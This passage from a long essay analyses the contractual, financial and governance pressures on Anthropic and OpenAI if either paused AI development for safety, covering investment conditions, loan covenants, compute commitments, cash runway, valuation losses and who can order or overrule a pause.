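- Amazon must buy the rest within five business days of learning that OpenAI has met certain milestones. The contract calls this a "Mandatory Funding Event" and blacks out the definition.
- Amazon must buy the rest if OpenAI goes public in the United States. Payment is due four weeks after OpenAI gives notice, or five business days after it publicly files its prospectus, whichever is later.

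The contract fixes the number of shares and the total price, which works out at about $687.69 a share. If OpenAI's shares are worth more than that, Amazon can profit by buying early, whether or not OpenAI has met any milestone. If they are worth less, Amazon will prefer to wait until it has to buy. So if a pause lowered OpenAI's value, Amazon would be less likely to buy early, just when other investors were also offering worse terms.

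A pause could cost OpenAI the money if it delayed the listing past 31 December 2028, when Amazon's commitment expires. Parekh expects the listing in 2027, so even one planned for the very end of that year would have to slip by a year. A six-week or six-month pause wouldn't cause that long a delay by itself, but it might if investors also lost interest in the shares.

The bigger danger is probably the commercial deal that Amazon and OpenAI signed on the same day. It covers services that use OpenAI's models, both for Amazon and for its cloud customers. If either company validly ends that deal, Amazon's commitment to invest the $35 billion ends too. GeekWire notes that the companies haven't published the deal, so outsiders don't know how it could end. If OpenAI had promised Amazon a particular model and then withheld it for safety reasons, Amazon might be able to cancel the deal and keep the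 $35 billion.

Even after OpenAI meets a milestone or files to go public, Amazon has to pay only if several conditions hold. OpenAI must have kept its promises in the related contracts, and its earlier statements about its business must still be accurate, within limits. It can't be insolvent or have agreed to sell itself, and regulators must have given any necessary approvals. Three more conditions are blacked out, two about commercial agreements and one about "Specified Events".

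The definition of a Specified Event is blacked out, but the surrounding text shows that one can begin and end, and that OpenAI must tell Amazon within two business days of its senior managers learning of one. If a Specified Event happens before OpenAI goes public and is still unresolved twelve months after the listing, Amazon's commitment ends. A safety pause would fit that description, but so would a lawsuit or a government investigation, and there is no evidence that the companies had pauses in mind.

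If OpenAI meets the conditions and Amazon refuses to pay, OpenAI can ask a Delaware court to order the payment, so Amazon can't withhold the money just because it dislikes a pause. If OpenAI misses any of Amazon's own conditions, Amazon can waive them, but OpenAI would then depend on Amazon's goodwill.

### Nobody outside knows whether the milestone is AGI

Many reports have linked the blacked-out milestone to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks. The idea comes from The Information, which reported while the companies were still negotiating the terms that the $35 billion "could hinge" on OpenAI either reaching AGI or going public. Its sources were three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives.

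After Amazon published the contract, The Verge and other outlets speculated that the hidden milestone was AGI. GeekWire thought a remark to CNBC by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested otherwise: "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But the remark doesn't settle the question, because Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, whereas this contract would pay out when OpenAI met the milestone.

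The pressure on OpenAI depends heavily on what the milestone is. If it is AGI, the company could collect $35 billion within days of declaring that it had built an extremely capable model, which might be just when its own safety framework required it to stop. A revenue milestone would put the same kind of pressure on OpenAI as Google's targets put on Anthropic. If the milestone is computing capacity, a pause might not affect it at all. Amazon's public summary refers only to "specified milestones", so anyone assessing OpenAI should treat the trigger as unknown.

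### Instalments tied to dates and to a restructuring

The Japanese investment group SoftBank and the AI chipmaker Nvidia each agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI in the same round. SoftBank planned to pay in three instalments of $10 billion, in April, July and October 2026. Payments due on set dates are much safer for a company that might need to pause than payments that depend on commercial success.

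Nvidia had earlier planned a deal closer to Amazon's with Anthropic. In September 2025 it signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems into use. If the companies had carried out the plan, OpenAI would have received part of the investment late or not at all whenever it slowed data centre construction.

Investors have also attached conditions to their money to influence how OpenAI is governed. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up a company that limited how much investors could earn. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, investors could ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, but could reduce its commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished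 restructuring on 28 October 2025, and SoftBank paid its remaining share in December.

The contract gave the board and regulators a deadline, with up to $20 billion depending on it. This doesn't prove that SoftBank's money determined the outcome, because OpenAI's leaders already wanted to restructure. They had also dropped part of their original plan in May 2025 after objections, so investors didn't get everything they might have wanted.

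Investors could put a safety decision under the same kind of deadline without mentioning safety. Suppose an investor owes Larkfield $100 million if the company launches a new model by 31 December, but the safety team needs until February to finish its tests. Larkfield's directors would know that waiting for the tests would cost the company $100 million, and they would probably ask the safety team whether it could finish sooner.

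### What the redactions hide

These are the largest conditional investments with disclosed terms that may still be unpaid:

| Investor and AI company | Most that could be unpaid | What releases the money | Kind of pause most likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | $10 billion | Revenue targets | Withdrawing a model |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $15 billion | Units of computing capacity | Stopping training |
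| AMD and Anthropic | $2.5 billion | Delivery and use of AMD's chips | Stopping training |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $35 billion | Undisclosed milestones, a US listing or Amazon's choice | Unknown |

American rules let a company black out parts of a contract that it treats as private and considers immaterial, meaning not important enough to affect an investor's decision. Under these rules, Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets, and Amazon blacked out the event that would require it to pay OpenAI $35 billion.

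As a result, an outsider can't calculate how long Anthropic could pause before missing one of Google's targets, or tell whether a pause would break OpenAI's commercial agreements with Amazon. The undisclosed text might contain a safety exception or a clause that makes a pause more expensive. An auditor or new investor could find out quickly from the full contracts, and has good reason to ask for them before believing anyone's account of how free either company is to pause.

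### Loans and what breaks them

If an AI company misses an investment milestone, the investor usually just withholds the money tied to it. Breaking a loan covenant can be worse for the company, because the lender has already paid out the money and may be able to demand it back.

AI developers have disclosed few details of their covenants. Anthropic's filed contracts include a credit agreement, but the financing terms in its deal with Broadcom, which supplies it with chips, reveal the most about a breach. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for those chips. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it in cash each quarter.

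Suppose Anthropic used these notes to pay $10 billion of rent. After two years, it would owe about $11.9 billion at 9% interest, or about $12.9 billion at the 13% rate that applies during a breach. A breach would cost Anthropic roughly another $1 billion, but having a rate for breaches implies that Anthropic could still issue notes during one.

The arrangement could even help Anthropic get through a pause. Anthropic could pay some of its chip rent with notes and save its cash for salaries and other bills, although it would end the pause with more debt. It could do this only while it still met the conditions for issuing notes.

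A pause could also cause trouble for Broadcom's financing. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have joined Broadcom in a venture to pay for chips that Anthropic will use. Campbell and Pau report in The Information that Broadcom is providing a key financial backstop for the $35 billion order. Broadcom has also warned its shareholders that Anthropic's use of another large block of capacity depends on "Anthropic’s continued commercial success", according to CRN.

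If a pause put those plans at risk, Broadcom would have a strong reason to press Anthropic to resume, even if Anthropic hadn't broken any covenant. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### What lenders do after a breach

A lender that can demand immediate repayment usually uses the threat to negotiate instead, because the demand might bankrupt the borrower and the lender could then recover less than if it had waited. It may waive the breach for a fee, or amend the loan to charge more interest, lend less or impose stricter covenants.

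CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, broke some terms of a $7.6 billion loan in 2024 without missing a payment. The lenders, led by Blackstone, waived the breach and amended the loan, the *Financial Times* reported in 2025.

Breaches like this are common. In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) examined the filings of American non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008. Between 10% and 20% of the companies reported breaking a financial covenant in any given year. Those that did tended afterwards to buy fewer businesses, invest less and pay less to shareholders, and they were more likely to replace their chief executive. Their amended loans also restricted managers more tightly.

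Companies that break covenants are often in trouble already, so they might have cut spending anyway. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, therefore compared companies that had barely broken a covenant with similar companies that had barely avoided breaking one. Investment in things like buildings and equipment fell by about 13% after a breach. Because the two groups were in similar financial health, most of that fall probably came from the power lenders gained from the breach.

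Nini, Smith and Sufi found that companies' profits and share prices improved after they breached their loan terms, perhaps because lenders stopped managers from wasting money. But neither measure shows whether the companies became more careful about safety.

Lenders might also push a company to cut safety research. In *Banks' Interventions and Firms' Innovation* (2017), Gu, Mao and Tian found that companies produced fewer patents after breaking a loan covenant, with most of the drop in work outside their main business. A lender trying to recover its money might see safety research as equally dispensable, unless the company could show that the research protected future sales.

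These studies covered ordinary companies, mostly with bank loans, so the numbers may not apply to an AI company that owes billions to its chip suppliers, though the lenders' motives probably do. A lender wants the borrower to save cash and keep earning, so it might welcome the end of an expensive training run if that cut the company's bills. It would be much more likely to object if the company withdrew a model whose sales were paying the interest.

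A company can also ask to change a loan's terms before it breaks them. *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) found that borrowers and lenders renegotiated more than 90% of long-term loans before they were due, and that distress or default was rarely the reason. An AI company could ask for a safety exception in an ordinary renegotiation, while it still had plenty of cash and the lender wanted its business. If it waited until a dangerous model had forced it to pause, the lender could charge far more for the exception or refuse it.

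## What a pause would cost

Anthropic could earn nothing for six months and still have about $200 billion left. It has this cushion because of its stock-market listing in November 2026, but its computing bills will be much larger by the end of the decade. Even a pause that used little cash could reduce its market value by hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI loses money every month and is far less able to afford a pause.

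### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments based on the same prospectus range from $441 billion to $900 billion, mostly because they count different contracts. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount, which gives the lowest figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the highest, which comes from an amendment that Anthropic filed on 10 November.

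| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | The part of seven large contracts that Anthropic can't cancel | Tully |
| $475 billion | Cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and smaller suppliers | Kahn |
| $750 billion | The same, plus leases of computing chips | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | A rounded total for all computing | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the 2 November amendment, including deals signed after September | Rijo |
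| $900.9 billion | The same total, updated on 10 November | EconoTimes |

The $475 billion includes a total of $389.9 billion for the four largest suppliers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX. The first three figures are minimums. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, and Anthropic can leave that deal in 2027, so $475 billion overstates what it must pay those suppliers.

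By the end of June Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Adding those leases to the $475 billion gives $796 billion, which may be how Mowshowitz reached his figure.

Even the largest total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Most of that appears to be for Google's AI chips, which suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031.

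### When the bills fall due

During a pause in 2027, Anthropic would have to make only the payments due at that time. Of the $900.9 billion, it owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

The monthly commitments are therefore highest in the middle years. They average $5.9 billion in the first year and $9.8 billion from October 2027 to December 2030, then drop to about $2.5 billion, though Anthropic will presumably have signed more contracts by then.

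About $213.8 billion of this money is less certain than the rest, because it belongs to agreements that someone can still terminate or that depend on conditions such as a supplier securing finance, a site or a permit. Only $4.3 billion of it falls due in the first year, so this uncertainty would help Anthropic little if it paused soon. Most of the conditions also depend on the suppliers, and Anthropic can't call off a data centre just because it has decided to pause.

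### What Anthropic owes for idle chips

Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay contracts. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that their minimums now total $276.2 billion because Anthropic has raised its commitment to Google to $121.3 billion. Spread evenly over the length of each contract, the minimums come to about $34 billion a year.

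If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, which the contracts call a true-up. How much this would add to the cost of a short pause depends on the period over which the supplier measures the shortfall. If the supplier measures it over the whole contract, which runs for seven years with Google and ten with Amazon, Anthropic could use less for six months and catch up later. If the supplier measures each year separately, Anthropic would pay for computing it never used.

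Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver. Neither term lets Anthropic cancel because of a safety pause.

The SpaceX deal is easier to leave. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects in December 2026. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic can give 90 days' notice on one of the deal's two agreements from January 2027 and on the other from March, so it could be out of both by the end of May. If a six-month pause began now, those exits would come near its end and save little, but they would save much more in a year-long pause.

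SpaceX can also give notice to end the rental. If an AI company paused and let its supplier take the chips back, a competitor might have rented them by the time the company wanted them again.

### Customers can leave first

Anthropic needs fast-growing revenue to pay these bills, but many of its customers can leave at short notice. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

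Usage-based contracts have worked well for Anthropic as usage has risen. Rijo reports that by September, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But these contracts also let customers cut their spending quickly, particularly if switching to a rival's model takes only a few lines of code.

Anthropic is trying to reduce this risk by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Those contracts would protect its income if it delayed a new model, but they might not if it withdrew an old one, because a customer would have good grounds to refuse to pay for a service Anthropic had switched off.

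Amodei has said that the company must order computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it plans for slow growth, at roughly the tenth percentile of the outcomes it thinks possible. That should leave some room to delay a model, since a delay would affect revenue much as slow growth does. It gives less protection if the company withdraws a model already in use, because even the slow-growth scenario assumes that existing customers keep paying.

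### Reselling, postponing or reusing the capacity

Anthropic might lose less than its contracts suggest if it could find another use for the chips.

If Anthropic stopped a large training run, the easiest use for the freed chips would be serving its own customers. The company has been so short of capacity that it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than the same computing under its long contracts. It also spends far more on computing for research than on computing for customers. Not every freed chip would suit customers' work, but Anthropic could move that work onto some of them and let the expensive rentals lapse, so stopping training could save it money for a while.

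A withdrawal would leave Anthropic with fewer customers to serve, so it might try to rent out the chips this freed. SpaceX, for example, built computing sites to train its Grok models and now rents part of them to Anthropic, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). Short-term computing sells for more than long-term computing, so Anthropic might even make a profit if its contracts let it sublet.

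The companies most likely to rent Anthropic's spare chips are other AI developers. Renting to them would help fund Anthropic's pause, but it would also help a rival build the kind of model Anthropic had judged too dangerous. If the whole industry paused together, those developers would have spare chips of their own and no reason to rent more.

Suppliers could agree to deliver later, but many have borrowed heavily to build for Anthropic. Global Data Center Hub points out that these companies can finance their buildings because the tenant has promised to pay, so a supplier that accepted late payment might have trouble with its own lenders. Postponing a block that nobody has started to build would be much easier. Anthropic could also put off part of the bill through the Broadcom notes, which let it pay some chip rent with debt.

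Anthropic could also give the chips to its safety researchers, who could test the model that caused the pause or train safer versions of existing models. Anthropic would still pay the same bill, but it would get some of the safety work it paused for. Its longest power contracts last about 20 years, but its chip leases last about five, so six idle months would waste about a tenth of a lease.

### How long the cash would last

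The formula for runway during a pause is:

runway = cash ÷ (costs − remaining revenue)

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the quarter and an adjusted operating margin of 15%. This margin is the share of revenue left after running costs, excluding pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, neither of which used cash. Anthropic therefore took in about $5.7 billion a month and spent about $4.8 billion.

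The company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing and the private share sale alongside it raised about $117 billion after fees, for a total of roughly $249 billion. The total excludes a $14.8 billion credit line and the conditional investments from Google, Amazon and AMD, because a pause might make any of that money harder to get.

The table covers three six-month pauses, first with costs at their third-quarter level, then with the computing bill raised from about $3.3 billion a month to the $5.9 billion a month that Anthropic has committed to pay in the year to September 2027. Other costs stay at $1.5 billion a month, and revenue starts from its third-quarter level in every case.

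| Six-month pause | Change in cash, third-quarter costs | Runway | Change in cash, next year's computing bills | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next model delayed, old ones sell as before | +$5.1 billion | No limit | −$10.5 billion | Nearly 12 years |
| Half of revenue lost | −$11.9 billion | 10½ years | −$27.5 billion | 4½ years |
| All revenue lost | −$28.8 billion | 4 years 4 months | −$44.5 billion | 2 years 10 months |

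The longest runways are notional, because Anthropic's bills rise again after September 2027. But in every case, the company has several times the cash it needs for a six-month pause. Even without the listing, it could have paid bills at next year's level for almost 18 months with no revenue.

Small errors in the starting figures have little effect on the estimated cost. Before Anthropic filed its accounts, Mowshowitz cited Bloomberg's figures of $16.8 billion in revenue and an 11% margin. Using those figures would raise the estimated cost of losing all revenue for six months from $28.8 billion to $29.9 billion.

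The revenue assumption matters more in the mildest case. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level while Anthropic paid next year's bills, it would lose money even without losing customers, because it has ordered computing for a bigger business. But its run-rate revenue had already reached $81 billion by November. At that level, delaying the next model for six months would use about $4 billion, less than 2% of its cash.

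The table also assumes that revenue returns in full on the day the pause ends. If Anthropic instead lost all its revenue for six months and then took a year to win it back at a steady pace, it would use up about $99 billion over the eighteen months, or two-fifths of its cash. It would survive that too, but it would have much less to spend on the computing it has ordered for 2028.

Anthropic's costs could also be higher than its commitments suggest. Cape Fear Advisors puts the longer-term commitments for the year to September 2027 at $45.8 billion. Those and the $4.3 billion of conditional agreements account for all but about $20 billion of that year's total, and the remainder is roughly what SpaceX would collect if Anthropic left at the first opportunity. If Anthropic calculated the total on that basis, staying with SpaceX could add more than $10 billion to the year's bill, though Anthropic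 could choose to leave in a pause.

### The bills after 2027

From October 2027 to the end of 2030, Anthropic's computing commitments average $9.8 billion a month. If its other costs stay at $1.5 billion a month, it would need about $135 billion a year in revenue to break even. That is twice its third-quarter rate and two-thirds more than its November run-rate. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, the company would lose about $68 billion a year even without a pause, and its present cash would run out in less than four years.

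Suppose Anthropic does reach $135 billion in annual revenue and then has to pause in 2029. Losing half its revenue for six months would cost about $34 billion, and losing all of it would cost about $68 billion. Anthropic could cover either loss if it still had the $249 billion it raised, but it raised that money to spend. With $50 billion left, it could last about nine months on half its revenue, or less than four and a half months with no revenue.

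A reserve that looks enormous in December 2026 could therefore be too small three years later. These sums are also probably too low, because they leave out new hires, further computing contracts and Google's chips. The chips alone could add more than $30 billion a year from 2028.

However, a company with far more revenue than $135 billion could build a new reserve. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), the PitchBook valuation from the first section, projects revenue of $150 billion to $200 billion in 2030 even in its pessimistic case. That would cover the average bills above, though not by much once Google's chips are included.

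### What a delay does to the company's value

Investors value a company by estimating its future profits and discounting them, because money that arrives later is worth less today. Rolfes uses a discount rate of 12% a year, so $112 next year is worth $100 now.

If a pause delayed every future profit by six months and changed nothing else, then at a 12% annual discount rate each profit would be worth its old value divided by the square root of 1.12 (about 1.058). The company would lose 5.5% of its value. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so the loss would be about $83 billion.

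A higher discount rate makes waiting more expensive. The same delay would cost $57 billion at 8% and $101 billion at 15%. A six-week delay at 12% would cost about $19 billion. Anthropic's current delay to pretraining should cost less than that, because it doesn't hold up sales or research.

$83 billion is not an extraordinary amount for a company this size. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, which added about three times as much to the company's value. An investor who believed the pause had prevented a serious accident could reasonably think it was worth the money.

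But this calculation assumes that Anthropic's growth resumes exactly where it stopped. An investor who looks at what the company will earn by a fixed date would see a much bigger loss. Rolfes calculates that Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by 62% to 73% a year to justify the $965 billion valuation it had in May. Losing six months of growth at that rate would reduce the company's 2030 revenue by 21% to 24%. If its value fell in proportion, it would lose $320 billion to $360 billion.

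The smaller figure is right if the pause only delays growth, because the company earns the missing revenue six months later. But investors can't tell whether the company is delayed or has fallen behind until its next model is on sale.

### If customers don't come back

The cost rises quickly once a rival keeps some of the business. If Anthropic's profits all arrived six months late and were permanently 10% smaller, the company would lose 15% of its value. The table shows larger losses, all at a 12% discount rate.

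| Future profits lost to rivals for good | Fall in value, with a six-month delay | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | $83 billion |
| 10% | 15% | $224 billion |
| 25% | 29% | $437 billion |
| 50% | 53% | $791 billion |

Permanently losing about 6% of future profits costs shareholders as much as delaying all of them by six months. The length of a pause may therefore matter less to shareholders than whether rivals pause too. If every developer paused, the cost to shareholders would be close to the figure in the top row of the table. If Anthropic paused alone while OpenAI and Google launched new models, the cost could be closer to the figures much further down.

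Losing revenue can also reduce a company's value more than proportionally, because computing bills don't shrink with sales. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. With half the revenue and the same chips, it would spend $1.16 for each dollar.

The PitchBook scenarios show the combined effect of lower sales and lower margins:

| Case | Revenue in 2030 | Gross margin | Value of the company |
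|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | $150 billion to $200 billion | Below 35% | $180 billion to $290 billion |
| Middle | $250 billion to $350 billion | 40% to 50% | $550 billion to $875 billion |
| Optimistic | $400 billion to $500 billion | 55% or more | $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion |

Rolfes wrote in June, before Anthropic had published its accounts, so the exact ranges may be out of date. Still, the $1.5 trillion listing price is well inside the optimistic range. If a pause led investors to expect the middle case instead, Anthropic would lose between $625 billion and $950 billion in value. The midpoint of expected revenue would fall by a third and the midpoint of the company's value by about half.

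A six-month delay could cause that change of mind. A company on course for $450 billion in 2030 would instead reach only about $350 billion, the top of the middle range.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

Investors were already nervous about AI when Anthropic went public. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026 and ended about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

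Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the November drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. None of these worries involved a company pausing for safety. Shareholders in AI companies already bear risks as large as a fall of a quarter in Anthropic's value, which would be $375 billion, more than four times the cost of a pure six-month delay.

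The sell-off could still make a pause harder. Investors who already doubt that AI spending will pay off may see a pause as proof that they were right, and would then be less willing to lend or invest when the company needed money. Yet two weeks after the drop, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Falling markets had not stopped a fast-growing company from raising money, but they might have if it had just taken its products off sale.

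### OpenAI has less room

OpenAI is still private, so outsiders have to rely on what journalists learn from its investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company took in about $10 billion in the third quarter. The *Wall Street Journal* put its operating loss at $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The *Financial Times* put the loss at $13.5 billion, perhaps because it included costs such as pay in shares.

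Cash use is the most useful figure for judging what a pause would cost. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, or $3.75 billion a month. That is about $22 billion in six months without a pause, more than three-quarters of what Anthropic would lose over the same period with third-quarter costs and no revenue.

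OpenAI hasn't published how much cash it holds, but the same formula shows how long each $50 billion would last:

| OpenAI's situation | Monthly loss | How long $50 billion would last |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, or a delayed model with steady sales | $3.75 billion | 13 months |
| Half of revenue lost | $5.4 billion | 9 months |
| All revenue lost | $7.1 billion | 7 months |

The real times may be shorter, because OpenAI was using cash faster in the second half of the year than in the first.

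OpenAI's annualized revenue has also stopped growing for now. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and quarterly results were nearly 20% below the company's own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments through 2030 at $750 billion. Anthropic owes $452 billion by the same date and has more revenue to pay it with. The share of its commitments that OpenAI could cancel or postpone isn't public, and it could change the comparison a good deal.

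Growth expectations matter more to OpenAI than to Anthropic because OpenAI depends on new investment to pay its bills. It has already cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, enough for about five months of losses at the 2026 rate. If a pause lowered expected growth and put off new investors, OpenAI would run short of cash within months. Anthropic could wait for its share price to recover without having to sell shares.

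The same weakness could make some pauses attractive to OpenAI. Stopping an expensive training run might cut its losses if it could cancel the computing capacity or use it to serve customers. Its investors would probably accept that more readily than a delay to a new model they expected to restart its growth.

### Which pressure comes first

The pressures from contracts, cash and expectations rank differently for each company in the sums above, and for Anthropic the order also changes over time.

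| Six-month pause | Anthropic now | Anthropic in 2029 with $50 billion left | OpenAI now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next model delayed | Expectations | Expectations | Expectations, which soon affect cash |
| Half of revenue lost | Expectations | Expectations, with cash close behind | Cash |
| All revenue lost | Expectations, then contracts | Cash, in under five months | Cash |

If Anthropic paused today, the first effect of any pause would be a fall in its share price, because the company has years of cash. Delaying a model probably wouldn't break any contract or use up much money. Anthropic's directors would mainly have to accept that shareholders and employees were poorer for a time.

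Contracts might matter sooner than the table suggests if Anthropic withdrew its main models. Zinner reports that Google's targets cover revenue over the preceding twelve months. Six months without sales could therefore cut that figure by about half and delay Google's next payment. Anthropic can manage without that money. A loan covenant that set a minimum level of revenue would be more serious, since a breach could make other lenders and suppliers cautious while Anthropic still had plenty of cash.

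By 2029, the result would depend mainly on how much of the reserve Anthropic had kept. Based on its average bills for those years, Anthropic would need about $68 billion in uncommitted cash, plus whatever its lenders required it to hold, to be able to withdraw all its models for six months. It has that money now, but keeping it would mean leaving more than a quarter of its present cash unspent while its competitors bought chips.

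## Who can order a pause, and who can overrule them

Anthropic has enough cash for a six-month pause, so for now the decision depends on the people in charge. Identifying them at any company requires knowing who decides whether to train or release a model, who can appoint and dismiss that person, and what everyone else can do without a vote.

At Larkfield, the chief executive decides whether to pause, but the board can dismiss her, and shareholders elect the board. An investor with no votes can still put pressure on her. It can withhold a tranche of funding, stay out of the next funding round, sell its shares and push down the price, or sue or threaten to. If it builds AI itself, it can also offer jobs to Larkfield's researchers, which is the hardest pressure to guard against because no company charter can make staff stay.

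An investor can also go to the government. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, recounts how the chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic investor with no votes, told the White House about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. At least five other companies also went to senior officials. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it had to suspend both models worldwide, which it did within hours. Amazon's report contributed to the suspension, but outsiders can't tell how much because the government classified its evidence.

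### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but four days later he was set to return. The board had the formal power it needed. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. Investors had invested in the subsidiary and had no vote on the nonprofit's directors. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and had no board seat.

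Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman. They told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Altman's firing threatened an imminent sale of employees' shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, had voted as a director to fire Altman.

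The board gave in. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that most of the directors who had removed Altman left as he returned. The share sale later went ahead.

Microsoft's job offer and the staff letter are public. Journalists also reported at the time that several investors were pressing for Altman's return and that some were considering a lawsuit. Much less is known about what investors said in private, or whether any of them made money or computing power conditional on his return. No one can separate the effect of the share sale from the effects of the staff's loyalty to Altman or their anger at a decision the board wouldn't explain.

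The dispute was also not about a formal decision to pause. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed it for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown in trust. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

The case is still the best available warning about the limits of a board's power. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 because almost the whole staff could leave together for an investor with the money and computers to employ them, not because anyone outvoted the directors or took them to court. A board that ordered a pause could face the same threat if staff thought the pause would cost them a share sale. It would be in a stronger position if it published the test results behind its decision and had the chief executive's support, advantages that OpenAI's directors lacked.

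### What OpenAI's restructuring changed

OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, under funding deadlines its investors had set. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Microsoft received about 27%. The law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance its stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

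The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because they oversee charities and could have challenged the plan in court. They let it go ahead on conditions, several of which bear directly on a pause:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release that the company would otherwise be allowed to make.
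- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These terms are stronger than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh profit against safety. A committee that can stop a release is also more useful in a crisis than a general duty to be responsible. But the announced power covers releases, and stopping a training run would probably require the company's board or managers. The Foundation's directors choose the committee, and most of those directors also sit on the company's board. The people who decide who stays on the committee could therefore also face complaints about lost revenue.

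The conditions could also change. An observer quoted in Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure makes a stock-market listing difficult.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, challenged its restructuring in court, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he had paid for. In May 2026 a California jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left the restructuring in place but didn't settle how far a company with a charitable mission may go to satisfy its investors.

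### Who elects Anthropic's directors

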